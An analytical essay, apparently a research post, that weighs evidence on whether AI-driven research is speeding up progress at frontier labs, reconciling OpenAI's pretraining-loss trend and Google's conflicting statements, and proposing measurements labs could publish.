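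METR analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and calculated that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. At that rate, seven months bring as much improvement as the four years before 2026.

Standard scaling laws would lead one to expect the opposite. They have roughly the form

L = L_min + b · X^(−α)

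where X is training computation and L_min is the part of the loss that no model can remove. If α is 0.05, a tenfold increase in computation shrinks the removable part by about 11 per cent. Starting from 1.00, it falls to 0.89, then 0.79, then 0.71, and each step is smaller than the one before. Steady growth in computation should therefore make the fall in loss slow down. To make it speed up sevenfold, OpenAI must have increased computation extremely quickly, found much better methods or data, or changed something about the test.

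The last possibility is worth checking because AI now writes much of the code at leading labs, and code written by an earlier model may be easier for a model to predict than code written by a person. If the test text includes recent code, part of the fall could come from the text rather than from better models. A fixed sample of old code would avoid this problem, as long as none of it was in the training data.

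If the improvement is real, it is the most dramatic of the three labs' results, but that doesn't establish that AI caused it. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests that it expects the largest effect to come later. A sevenfold faster fall in loss also doesn't mean that abilities grew seven times faster, since the relation between loss and useful skill isn't linear. A lab's base models can improve abruptly while its finished products, which also depend on later training and tools, stay near their old trend.

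The record also matters for the safety plan. If OpenAI's inputs did not grow much faster in 2026, then base models have improved far more than their inputs would have predicted, which looks like the kind of departure from trend that approximate continuity rules out. One could again reply that AI's own research was the missing input, but outsiders can't assess that without knowing how much computing and AI labour went into each model.

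### The October report and the November interview

Kavukcuoglu told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was a major factor in Gemini's recent gains. But the Argon report, which covers the same lab, attributes Argon's above-trend score to computing power and organisational investment.

He might have been thinking of Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, which Google launched after it published the report. If they benefited more from AI-run research, the index could have departed from its trend line by the end of November. But AI would have to have done much more for these models than for Argon, even though work on them must have overlapped with work on Argon. People were still involved in 88 per cent of code changes during much of that work.

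A sudden change in the weeks between the two statements is even less likely. If the agents' share of code changes kept growing as it had since April, it would have reached about 14 per cent by the end of November. Even if the speed of progress had doubled on the day Google published the report, the index would have gained only about 0.15 extra points by the interview, too little to distinguish from ordinary scatter.

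The two statements can probably be reconciled, because Google's report is about whether progress has become faster, while Kavukcuoglu was describing where it now comes from. AI could account for a third of the gains without the pace changing if people's own ideas now contribute less because the problems have got harder. "Organisational investment" may also overlap with what he calls self-improvement, if it includes building research agents and reorganising teams around them. On this reading, Kavukcuoglu's statement doesn't support the headline that a leap came from self-improvement.

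Google also had an incentive to make each statement. If it reported that AI had substantially accelerated its research, it would be admitting that it had met a threshold in its own framework, which brings security obligations. Kavukcuoglu's claim suits a company that has told investors to expect self-improvement. Neither incentive shows that anyone was misleading the public. The October report is the better guide to how fast the lab was moving, because it contains measurements and a method that other people can criticise. Kavukcuoglu's remark is some evidence of how much AI contributed, but it is vague.

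### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful test would separate improvements in methods from growth in computing power. Once a quarter, a lab could train one medium-sized model with its latest methods and another with its methods from a year earlier, then record how much computation each needs to reach the same loss on the same older text. By the safety paper's figure, the computation language models need halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold saving over a year. Halving every five months would be a 5.3-fold saving. The test would show whether research itself had sped up, and medium-sized runs are cheap enough to repeat. They would miss improvements that work only at the largest scale, so the lab would also need an occasional full-sized comparison.

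To measure how much of any speed-up AI causes, a lab would have to vary its use of AI. It could give its newest research agents to randomly chosen projects and last year's tools to the rest, then compare how long the projects took and how well their results held up in larger runs. Surveying staff is a poor substitute for such an experiment. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of model use provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of research accelerating substantially before AI fully automates it.

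Tests of what models can do will become less useful for this purpose. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. That makes it more important to record what happens inside the lab. Google could publish the share of its research computing power that agents allocate, and how often people reject experiments that agents propose. It could also report the index for models it uses only internally, since those would drive a loop. It could then plot the index against computing power, staff and the tokens its research agents use.

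Outsiders would need enough access to check the figures and the right to publish them. At Anthropic, METR had enough access but only a limited right to publish. Researchers at Google could do much of the work with data they already have. If the fixed-computing test still showed efficiency doubling about every eight months, the October finding would stand. If the doubling time had fallen to five months while the index stayed on its straight line, progress would have accelerated without the index showing it.
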